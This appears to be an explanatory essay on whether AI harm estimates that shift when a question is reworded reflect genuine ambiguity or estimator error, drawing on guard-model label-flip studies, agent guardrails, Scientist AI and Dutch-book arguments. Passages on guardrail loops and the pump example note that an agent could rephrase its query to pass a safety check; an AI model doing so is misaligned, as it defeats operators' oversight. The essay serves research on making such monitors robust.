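# Whether wording sensitivity in harm estimates reflects real ambiguity or estimator error

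## Harm estimates and what happens when the question is reworded

Wording sensitivity in harm estimates is the tendency of an AI model to give different probabilities of harm when someone rephrases the question. The question, called a harm query, asks in ordinary language whether an action will cause harm or how likely it is to do so. The model is called the estimator, and the probability it gives is the harm estimate. The estimate may change with the wording because the estimator is defective, or because nobody had settled what "harm" meant, which makes it unclear what number the estimator should have given. The difference matters because software now acts on these estimates, often without a person looking at them first.

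### Who asks, and why the answer meets a threshold

Many harm queries come from programs that check other programs, such as content filters. These filters use a guard model, a classifier that scores text as safe or unsafe for another AI system, such as a chatbot. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard model takes a response and returns the probability that it is safe, and a threshold of 0.5 turns that probability into a verdict. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so only the first refusal passed as safe. Pinneri and Louizos call this change of verdict a label flip, and they found flips in all six guard models they tested. Their paraphrases change the text being judged and leave the filter's question the same, but the wording of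 the question can also vary in a harm query.

The stakes are higher when the supervised program is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as moving money or operating machinery. A guardrail is a rule that blocks an action when its estimated harm exceeds a threshold. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) surveys the guard models that researchers now use on agents and finds that they all check whether the agent is performing a forbidden action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. After a block, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes a revised action from the same state. An agent in such a loop has several attempts at passing the check,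 and if the query includes the agent's own description of the action, each attempt may be worded differently.

A probability, unlike a bare verdict, lets the operator decide how much risk to accept. Suppose blocking an action causes a loss of *B*, in time or work, and the harm would cause a loss of *H* if it happened. Allowing the action then has an expected loss of *pH*, where *p* is the probability of harm, so blocking is better whenever *p* exceeds *B/H*. A threshold of 0.15 suits an operator who thinks the harm is between six and seven times as bad as the interruption.

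Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, built a guardrail for phone-operating agents around this trade-off. Their Guardian model gives each proposed tap, swipe or typed entry a risk score between 0 and 1. Actions that score at or below a threshold go ahead. For the rest, a second model recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or sending the agent back to reconsider. To set the threshold, they take *n* actions with known outcomes and count, for each candidate threshold, the number *k* of harmful actions that would have gone through. They choose the largest threshold at which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) stays within a risk budget that the user sets. With a budget of 0.01, at most 1% of proposed actions will, on average, both go through and cause harm, provided that new actions come from the same mix as the old ones. A larger budget means fewer interruptions and more harm. If the scores are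 consistently too high or too low, the threshold shifts to match. But the guarantee is an average over many actions, so it can hold even when the verdict on a particular action depends on wording.

### Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI

Scientist AI is a much more ambitious estimator, designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators to make predictions without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that finds the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Any query has one correct probability, given the theories and the data, and training pushes the system towards it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson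 and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version. Its Predictor assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements in natural language, and its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. As a guardrail, the Predictor would estimate the probability of a designated harm with and without a proposed step, and the surrounding software would withhold the step if the log-odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rose by more than a set amount. The Predictor is so far a specification, and the algorithm for preparing its training data is not complete. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit whose science Bengio directs, says that the safety case concerns hidden goals and does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. Misreading a harm query would be an honest mistake, so protection against it has to come from the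 Predictor's accuracy.

Guaranteed safe AI, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists as a research direction, is the research programme that could use such probabilities. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components: a world model of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. At best the verifier produces a proof. Without a proof, it may produce an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

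Scientist AI could supply both the world model, in the form of its weighted theories, and the harm probabilities that the verifier compares with an acceptable level. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this arrangement, treating harm as an event that either happens or does not, and derives upper bounds on its probability. The paper allows harm to be defined in natural language and assumes that the probabilities over theories already reflect any ambiguity in the definition. Much depends on that assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked, and they place a natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI at 2. Wording sensitivity is one way such a specification could fail, because two engineers could write the same rule in different words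 and get different guardrails.

### Readings, borderline cases and calibration

"Will this cause harm?" has no definite answer until someone says what counts as harm. A reading is one definite thing that a harm query could mean, precise enough to have a yes or no answer. A query is ambiguous, or underspecified, if it leaves more than one reading open. An estimator faced with such a query can still give a single number, the mixture estimate, which is the average of the harm probabilities under each reading, weighted by how plausible the reading is. For readings with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, adding up to 1, and harm probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the mixture estimate is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

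Vagueness is a different problem from ambiguity. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people dispute whether someone has come to harm in edge cases. Such cases remain even after the asker has chosen a meaning. Someone who asks only about physical injury still has to decide whether a blister from carrying buckets is an injury. A cut-off, such as "any injury that needs treatment", replaces the vague meaning with a precise one close to it. Listing every possible cut-off as a separate reading would turn vagueness into ambiguity among many similar meanings. The distinction is still useful because neighbouring cut-offs will often give similar probabilities, while two separate meanings can give very different ones.

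Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated estimator gives 0.11 to each of a thousand different actions, about 110 of them should lead to harm. Calibration is a property of a large set of estimates, so a single answer can't establish it. It also depends on how "harm" is interpreted, because that determines which outcomes count. A bakery's loss of a morning's trade counts if harm includes material loss, but not if harm means injury. The same estimates can therefore be well calibrated under one interpretation and badly calibrated under another.

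Uncertainty about a harm query can come from the question or from the model. The question is the source when the asker's words allow several readings. One more sentence from the asker might resolve this, but more data about the world would not. The model is the source when it has too little data or computing power, or when its output depends on features of the wording that have no bearing on the answer. Better training might help with this, but clarification from the asker would not. Both kinds of uncertainty differ from chance in the world. Even an ideal estimator given one precise reading may correctly answer 0.21, because the available evidence does not settle what will happen. The effects of rewording are hard to interpret because an unclear question and a faulty model can both make the estimate change with the wording.

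### The pump example

An invented example shows how real ambiguity and estimator error can look alike. An agent that runs a town's utilities proposes to shut off the water pump for two hours. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.15, which is a simpler rule than the log-odds rule in the Scientist AI design. The query is whether the shutdown will cause harm, which can be read in two ways.

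On reading A, harm means that someone suffers a physical injury, and the probability is 0.01. On reading B, harm means that someone suffers any material loss, and the probability is 0.21. The two readings are equally plausible, so the mixture estimate is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.11.

Whether the guardrail allows the pump to be shut off depends on which estimate it uses. The estimate under reading A allows the shutdown by a wide margin, and the estimate under reading B blocks it. The mixture estimate also allows it, but by a smaller margin. The mixture estimate is the probability that the answer is yes, as judged by someone who knows the town well but doesn't know which reading the asker meant. It is not the probability of harm under either reading.

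Suppose now that the query reaches the estimator in four wordings:

1. Will shutting off the town's water pump for two hours cause harm?
2. Will harm result from shutting off the town's water pump for two hours?
3. If the agent shuts off the town's water pump for two hours, will that cause harm?
4. Is a two-hour shutdown of the town's water pump going to cause harm?

These are, by assumption, strict paraphrases, meaning rewordings that leave the same readings open with the same weights. "Will shutting off the pump physically injure anyone?" would be a clarified query, a rewording that specifies one reading and so rules out the others. The right answer is 0.01, so an estimator that moved from 0.11 to 0.01 in response would be working properly.

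Three estimators answer the four paraphrases as follows.

| Estimator | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Guardrail blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.11 | wordings 3 and 4 |
| Steady | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | none |
| Scattered | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.11 | wording 4 |

The switching estimator gives exactly the right estimate for reading A alone in wordings 1 and 2, and for reading B alone in wordings 3 and 4. The steady estimator gives the mixture estimate every time. The scattered estimator is harder to interpret, because 0.02, 0.07 and 0.14 match neither a reading nor the mixture, and 0.21, the only figure that does match, could be a coincidence.

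All three estimators average 0.11, so a test that checked only averages would pass them all. The spread across wordings, measured as the highest harm estimate minus the lowest, is 0 for the steady estimator, 0.20 for the switching one and 0.19 for the scattered one. Spread therefore identifies the steady estimator but hardly separates the other two, whose faults, if they are faults, seem quite different. Distance from the mixture estimate of 0.11 is no better a guide to what has gone wrong. The switching estimator misses it by 0.10 on every wording and the scattered estimator by 0.065 on average, so the switching estimator scores worse even though each of its answers fits some reading of the question.

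Because the estimates vary with wording, whether the town's pump is shut down can depend on who typed the query. With the switching estimator, wording 1 leads to a shutdown and wording 3 does not. An agent that can choose its wording could rephrase the query to get the result that serves its goal.

There are three views of what such a spread means. The error view holds that rewording alone should never change a harm estimate, so the spread is a fault in the estimator and training should remove it. The ambiguity view holds that the spread reflects real uncertainty about an underspecified question, and that training it away would remove a warning useful to a guardrail. The mixture view holds that the ambiguity is real but that each estimate should already account for it, so a good estimator gives 0.11 for all four wordings and changes its answer only when a clarified query rules out a reading.

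## The case that wording sensitivity is estimator error

The error view starts from invariance, a principle in the theory of choice that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) used this name in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*; the economist Kenneth Arrow had called it extensionality in 1982. Theorists had already abandoned or questioned some other principles behind expected utility theory, but most assumed invariance without stating it.

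People often violate the principle. In one study, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the statistics gave the number of patients who survived, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same statistics gave the number who died. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that invariance is a poor description of how people choose, but they kept it as a standard for how people should choose. The error view holds estimators to the same standard, so on that view wording sensitivity is an error even if it is common.

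Invariance is a principle about choices, but it also applies to harm estimates, which are probabilities, because a guardrail turns each estimate into a choice to allow or block an action. If two strict paraphrases get different estimates, a guardrail whose threshold lies between them will allow the action under one wording and block it under the other. Only equal estimates prevent this at every threshold. Standard probability theory already requires them to be equal, because it assigns probabilities to events, meaning sets of possible outcomes, rather than to sentences.

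Wording sensitivity can be estimator error even if the meaning of "harm" is unclear. Any ambiguity in the word affects the right answer equally under every strict paraphrase. It may explain why the right answer for the pump is hard to find, but it can't explain why the answer should be 0.01 for wording 1 and 0.21 for wording 3.

### The sure-loss argument

The switching estimator would be guaranteed to lose money if it bet on its own estimates. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if shutting off the pump causes harm and nothing if it doesn't, and the estimator trades tickets at whatever probability it gives. It buys a ticket for $0.21 under wording 3 and sells one for $0.01 under wording 1. If harm occurs, it collects $1 on the first ticket and pays $1 on the second. If no harm occurs, neither ticket pays. In both cases it loses $0.20, the difference between the two prices.

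The switching estimator also loses $0.20 whichever reading of "harm" the referee uses. If the referee settles both tickets by physical injury, either both pay or neither does, and the same is true of material loss. The estimator could escape the sure loss only if the referee used material loss for the ticket it bought and physical injury for the ticket it sold. Both prices would then be exactly right, but the two wordings would have different meanings and so would not be strict paraphrases. Anyone who defends the switching estimator against this argument therefore has to deny that the wordings are equivalent.

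A set of bets that guarantees a profit to one side is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent, meaning that they fit some single probability distribution, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measure of incoherence, the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked:

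max over *b* of the minimum over *j* of Σ*ᵢ* *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*).

Here *pᵢ* is the model's probability for event *i*, *bᵢ* is the amount staked on it (negative for a bet against it), and *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The stakes, ignoring signs, can total at most 1. The best plan against the switching estimator is to stake half a dollar on harm at 0.01 and half a dollar against it at 0.21, which guarantees a profit of $0.10. The measure also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, which here is moving each by 0.10, to 0.11. For any set of strict paraphrases, the guaranteed profit is half the spread across wordings, so it is 0.095 for the scattered estimator and 0 for the steady one.

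*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* has a test specifically for paraphrases, and it uses a different measure. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) imagines a trader whose profit depends on the logarithms of the old and new prices. If two equivalent questions get probabilities *p* and *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

This gives 0.145 for the pump estimates of 0.01 and 0.21, but only 0.041 for estimates of 0.40 and 0.60, although the spread is 0.20 in both cases. An estimator of rare harms should arguably face the heavier penalty near zero, since 0.01 and 0.21 differ by a factor of 21. The trader's best common price also changes from 0.11 to 0.049, which is the average of the two pump estimates in log-odds.

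The argument cannot resolve the disagreement between 0.049 and 0.11. A sure loss proves that at least one of the prices is wrong, but not which one or what the right price would be. Coherence is a minimum requirement and does not guarantee accuracy. An estimator that gave 0.90 for all four pump wordings would be safe from this kind of Dutch book but still badly wrong.

A guardrail's operator can lose money in much the same way as a bettor. Suppose that blocking an action costs $15 and the harm would cost $100, which gives the threshold of 0.15. If the true probability of harm is below 0.15, the operator loses money whenever the switching estimator blocks the pump shutdown, as it does under wordings 3 and 4. If the true probability is above 0.15, the operator loses money whenever the estimator allows the shutdown, as it does under wordings 1 and 2. If all four wordings are equally common,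 half the decisions are wrong either way. At a true probability of 0.11, each unnecessary block costs an expected $4, or $2 per query on average. The estimator that always gives 0.90 is consistent but inaccurate, and the operator would do worse with it, losing an expected $4 on every query.

Language models give probabilities that expose them to Dutch books. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted this, and found that ChatGPT failed to recognize equivalent sentences as equivalent. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models 100 cases, each with 60 days of a stock's returns, and asked for probabilities for the next day's return. In a particularly bad case, a model gave 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring ranges of returns but 0.82 to the range that combined them. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ran from 0.002 per dollar for the most coherent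 model to 0.199 for the least. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

These questions concerned related events and were not paraphrases of one another. Andrews and Sarkar came closest to testing wording when they added notes to the prompt for the most coherent model. The note "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts significantly less coherent, and some notes raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of this model's answers were identical in all five runs of the same prompt.

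### A target that does not depend on wording

The sure-loss argument does not define the right answer. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, defines it as the target posterior, the probability of each possible state of the world given the evidence. The prompt's wording affects what the model produces, but it is not part of this definition. A rewording that adds no evidence therefore doesn't change the target, so any change in the estimate is measurement error.

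In the pump example, the evidence would be whatever is known about the town, its water reserves and the people who depend on them. That evidence is the same for wordings 1 and 3. Dixon does require someone to list the possible states beforehand, which for a harm query means deciding what counts as harm, or at least how much weight to give each reading. That decision can't be derived from the definition, but once someone has made it, all four wordings have the same target.

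Dixon tested this with simulated cases whose exact posterior was known. Two small OpenAI models chose among fixed answers, and a correction fitted on other cases converted the probabilities of those answers into probabilities of three states. Dixon then reworded the prompts for 24 cases, ran each version twice, and checked whether the estimate stayed within a preset margin. After a paraphrase, it did so in 93.8% of runs for one model and 100% for the other. When the evidence was placed before the definitions of the states, the figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%, so reordering the same information moved the estimate outside the margin in 14 and 9 of 48 runs, respectively.

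The models' estimates depended on the evidence. Leaving out evidence made them clearly worse, and in a smaller test contradictory evidence moved them in the right direction at least 95% of the time. This matters for the error view because an estimator can easily be unaffected by wording if it ignores its input. The good paraphrase results also support the view, even though they show little sensitivity. They suggest that an estimator can respond to evidence and still be nearly unaffected by wording, so the standard is achievable. But there were only 24 simulated cases, and none of them involved harm.

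### Label flips in guard models

Measurements on guard models come closer to harm estimates. Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Meta's LLaMA Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma, all of which are open models. They took responses from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people, and had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rephrase each one while preserving its meaning and tone. They discarded paraphrases that the same model judged not equivalent to the original, though some changes of meaning probably got through.

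They sorted the original responses into three bins by safety score and counted a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases scored on the other side of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of responses that flipped. The last column is calculated from those percentages, as explained below.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) | Smallest count matching the unsafe figure |
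|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 1 of 2 |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 3 of 4 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 3 of 5 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 5 of 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 7 of 18 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 17 of 32 |

Flips in the ambiguous bin are weak evidence of error. A tiny change can move a score of 0.49 across the threshold, and a score near 0.5 may be a fair answer to a borderline case. A response in the confidently unsafe bin needs a much larger change. To get from 0.25 to 0.5, the odds of safety must rise from 1 to 3 up to even, which would normally take evidence three times as likely to appear with a safe response as with an unsafe one. A strict paraphrase contains no new evidence. If the guard model had been unsure what "unsafe" meant, it should have given an intermediate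 score the first time. A flip from high confidence therefore means that either the first score or the second was far more extreme than it should have been.

The confidently unsafe figures are therefore the most damaging in the table, but they may rest on very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos do not report bin sizes. A rate of 35.7% could be 5 flips in 14 responses, and 75% could be 3 in 4, though multiples of these counts would fit equally well. For LLaMA Guard 8B, however, all responses scored below 0.5, including the whole confidently unsafe bin, had a combined flip rate of 59.09%. That matches 13 in 22, so the bin may hold no more than 22 responses. If a bin held 14 responses with 5 flips, the 95% confidence interval for its flip rate would run from about 16% to 61%. The confidently safe bins must be much larger, because a rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 responses. Even one flip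 among fewer would give a higher rate. In these bins, where the figures are most reliable, fewer than 1 response in 100 had a flip.

The models' confidence is also in some doubt. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence that divides every log-odds score by the same number. This leaves every verdict at the 0.5 threshold unchanged, but it cut the flip rate in ShieldGemma 2B's confidently unsafe bin from 53.1% to 0, because the scores became less extreme and the examples that flipped moved into the ambiguous bin. A defender of the error view can reply that overconfidence is also an error. But then the percentages in the first column reflect both overconfidence and sensitivity to wording.

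A set of refusals that people wrote and checked by hand avoids some of these problems. LLaMA Guard 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.98 across user prompts, but for at least one prompt the sentence's score differed by 0.96 from that of another polite refusal. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for such a gap, because it is hard to think of a reading of "safe" that one of these refusals meets and the other doesn't. The sentence's high average shows that differences this large were rare for it, but they are the clearest cases of error in the study, which Pinneri and Louizos used to motivate training guard models to score paraphrases alike.

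### Rewording the judge's instructions

In the pump example, unlike the guard-model tests, the question changes. The closest experiments use language models as judges to grade other models' output according to written instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested 33 combinations of a dataset and a grading task, each with five models and five versions of the instructions, for a total of 825 conditions. One version was the original, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four. People reviewed the new versions, and annotators who compared them in pairs gave them an average score of 76 out of 100 for describing the same task. The models ran at a temperature close to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers.

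Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the models graded the same items five times with identical instructions, kappa was 0.89. With the reworded instructions, it fell to 0.24 according to the main text, or 0.40 according to the average in the detailed results. The discrepancy is unexplained, but both figures are less than half of 0.89. Ten human annotators who used the same reworded instructions on 650 items reached 0.80.

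The human annotators had to interpret the same words as the models. If the instructions had been ambiguous enough to justify the models' disagreements, the annotators would probably have disagreed about as much, and they didn't. Agreement did vary by task, with a kappa of 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, but 0.26 for the overall quality of a reply in a conversation. The lower figure could support the ambiguity view, because "quality" is a far less definite word. But rewording the instructions changed models' places in the ranking in 43% of comparisons when the task was to check answers against a reference answer, which leaves much less to interpret.

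None of those judges assessed harm. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied judges with a very similar task. Each judge read a record of an agent's actions and a safety policy, then decided whether the actions were safe. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its content by switching between active and passive voice, replacing words with synonyms of equal force, or moving an exception. Three annotators checked each rewrite on six points, including the scope of the rule, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed. The researchers also subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when they reran the same prompt.

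The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that background rate. Moving an exception had the largest effect in three of the four small models tested. Weng and colleagues counted a case as clear if human annotators labelled it the same way under a strict and a lenient standard. They found that between 18% and 43% of all flips were on clear cases with equivalent policies. They had deliberately made half of the relevant sample ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the original benchmark, so clear cases would probably account for a larger share of flips in ordinary use. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always towards "safe", so the judges were using the policy.

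A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no flips beyond the background rate when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. This is evidence against the view that wording sensitivity is permanent, and it fits the error view fairly well. If the sensitivity had been an appropriate response to ambiguity in the policy, a better judge should have kept it.

Instructions can also change a judge's general strictness. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the same judge model gave noticeably different safety assessments when described as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when described as an "expert in AI safety assessment". The comparison had no correct verdicts to check against, so, like the sure-loss argument, it shows that the two versions can't both be right but not which, if either, is right.

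### Whether the scoring method is to blame

Some of the wording sensitivity that researchers have measured comes from the scoring method rather than the model. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 templates for each question. They compared the usual automatic scoring, which looks for an answer in a fixed form or compares the likelihoods of the listed options, with scoring by a language model that judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Most of the apparent sensitivity arose because automatic scoring marked correct answers wrong when they were phrased differently.

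The same thing can happen with probabilities. In Dixon's example, a model given a medical prompt assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After a rewording, it assigns 0.20 and 0.40. Someone who tracked only the first phrase would report a drop from 0.45 to 0.20, but the two phrases mean the same thing here, and their total is 0.60 both times.

This reply is a good reason to distrust large reported effects, particularly in older studies. It is a weaker defense of a guardrail, partly because average accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change. When people checked a sample of the answers in the study by Hua and colleagues, only 73% of questions got the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. A benchmark score stays the same if one answer becomes wrong and another becomes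 right, but a correct decision about some other action does not help the town if the guardrail misjudges the pump shutdown.

The other reason is that the guardrail uses whatever number the scoring method produces. If a guard model scores a harmless refusal at 0.41 because it assigned probability to a differently worded verdict, the response is still blocked. The fault would then lie in how the system reads the model's output, which might make it easier to fix, but the system as a whole would still be giving a wrong estimate. The artefact is also unlikely to explain the findings of Weng and colleagues, who were aware of this criticism. Their judges returned a verdict of safe or unsafe in a fixed format, and the comparison with repeated runs removed ordinary noise.

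### Reasoners with limited computation

Another reply is to question the principle itself. The statement that the billionth decimal digit of π is 7 is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so it is logically equivalent to either "2 + 2 = 4" or "2 + 2 = 5". Strict invariance would require a probability of 1 or 0, yet someone who hasn't calculated the digit would be sensible to say 0.1. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that a realistic theory of personal probability has to allow for people who do not know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) later developed this idea mathematically, describing an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Two equivalent statements may have different probabilities until the algorithm finds the connection between them.

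If that is rational for a mathematician, it could be rational for an estimator too. Suppose someone asks about the pump by describing which relay will open and for how many seconds. An estimator that hasn't worked out that opening the relay cuts the pump's power might reasonably give a different answer. The estimator should not be blamed for missing an equivalence that takes real effort to discover, and a bettor who exploits it has more knowledge, not just better logic.

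The four pump wordings are different, because no calculation or engineering knowledge is needed to see that "Will harm result from shutting off the town's water pump for two hours?" means the same as wording 1. Tversky and Kahneman's principle covers such cases. It applies to descriptions that the person choosing would recognize as equivalent on reflection, even if they haven't stopped to reflect. *Logical Induction* also gives little reason to excuse different estimates here. When equivalent pairs follow a pattern that is easy to generate, its algorithm learns to assign them similar probabilities without waiting for a separate proof of each. Routine changes of grammar follow a very easy pattern.

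The one remaining defense of the estimator is that it usually sees only one wording. Two users may ask about the pump in separate sessions, with no sign in either session of the other. Andrews and Sarkar found that when their most coherent model received all 14 questions about a stock together, its incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently give coherent answers, but it didn't when the questions came separately.

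But an estimator can answer wording 3 correctly without seeing wording 1. It could first convert any question into a standard form, then estimate the probability for that form. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people do something similar when they listen, quickly forgetting whether a sentence was active or passive but remembering what it said. An estimator that did this would give the same answer to all four pump wordings without comparing them.

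## The case that wording sensitivity reflects an underspecified question

According to the ambiguity view, "Will shutting off the pump cause harm?" has no single correct probability because it does not specify who might be harmed, how badly, compared with what, or over what period. Each way of specifying these details produces a different question with its own correct probability. Even if each detail had only two plausible values, there would be 2⁴ = 16 precise questions. An estimator that gives 0.01 for one wording and 0.21 for another may be correctly answering two different questions.

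A question about harm can leave out the baseline for comparison or the time period, and these gaps are easy to miss. Suppose the pump is worn and would fail tomorrow without a repair that requires the shutdown. The shutdown then leaves people better off than they would have been without it, but the bakery still has a worse morning than it had yesterday. Whether the bakery was harmed depends on which baseline is used. The period matters too, since a clinic with stored water could manage for two hours and still see more infections a week later.

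*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which such gaps affected a model's decision. GPT-4 played a robot operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. During a deadly epidemic, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 shut them in the elevator for their own safety. When it learned that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that longer confinement risked doing more harm than good. The facts had changed, so the two decisions were not necessarily inconsistent, but the law does not specify how much confinement is worse than a risk of infection.

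On this view the spread is also useful for deciding when to ask for clarification. Suppose two queries both have a mixture estimate of 0.11. One is precise, so 0.11 reflects only chance in the world. The other is the pump query, where 0.11 is the average of 0.01 for reading A and 0.21 for reading B. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.15 allows both actions, but for the pump, clarification from the asker could change the decision. With the earlier costs of $15 for blocking and $100 for harm, allowing the shutdown without asking has an expected loss of $11. An operator who first asked which reading was meant would allow it on reading A, for an expected loss of $1, and block it on reading B, for $15. The average is $8, so asking is worth up to $3. The operator needs the separate estimates to see this, because 0.11 alone gives no reason to ask.

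### Five kinds of unclear language

Conservation biologists have the same trouble with words such as "endangered". *A Taxonomy and Treatment of Uncertainty for Ecology and Conservation Biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separates uncertainty about facts from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the language used to describe those facts. It divides linguistic uncertainty into five kinds, which the table applies to invented queries about the pump.

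| Kind | Where the uncertainty comes from | Harm query | What the query leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | A word has borderline cases | Will the shutdown seriously injure anyone? | Whether a sprained wrist is serious |
| Ambiguity | A word has more than one meaning | Will the shutdown harm the plants by the river? | Whether "plants" means factories or vegetation |
| Context dependence | The meaning depends on a context that nobody has given | Will the shutdown cause a large loss? | Whether the loss has to be large for a household or for the town |
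| Underspecificity | The statement is more general than it needs to be | Will the shutdown harm someone at some point? | Which people count, and for how long |
| Indeterminacy of theoretical terms | Past use of a scientific term does not settle its future use | Will the shutdown harm the river's native mussel species? | Which mussels count if biologists later split the species in two |

Regan and colleagues use "ambiguity" more narrowly than people who apply it to any query with several readings. The pump query's gaps fall mostly under their other categories. "How badly" falls largely under vagueness, "compared with what" under context dependence, and "who" and "over what period" under underspecificity. The choice between injury and material loss could be ambiguity, if "harm" has both a narrow and a broad meaning, or underspecificity, if it has one broad meaning that the asker forgot to limit.

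*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* draws a simpler distinction. It calls a task ambiguous if the instruction gives too little context to infer what the speaker intended, and vague if the instruction relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". The difference matters for harm queries because the asker may have no settled intention. Someone who typed "harm" without thinking about lost trade has not decided whether to include it, so an estimator could not find the right reading even if it knew everything in the asker's mind.

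### How food-safety assessors handle unclear questions

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in the food chain, requires its assessors to make a question well-defined before they put a probability on the answer. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, call a question well-defined if assessors could, at least in principle, determine the answer in a way that guaranteed they would agree on it. Assessors can make a question well-defined by describing an experiment, study or procedure that would settle it.

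For a yes-or-no question, Benford and colleagues suggest naming a clearly defined state or condition, the time, the population or place, and the circumstances, such as the status quo or a particular management action. These are almost exactly the details missing from the pump query. Assessors should then check the draft question word by word, replacing or defining ambiguous words, such as "high", and words that imply a judgement about which risks are acceptable, such as "negligible" and "safe". "Harm" is probably both ambiguous and judgemental, since deciding whether it includes the bakery's lost trade partly means deciding which losses the town should care about. One precise version of reading A that might pass this check is "Will any resident of the town need medical treatment within 30 days for an injury that would not have happened if the pump had kept running?"

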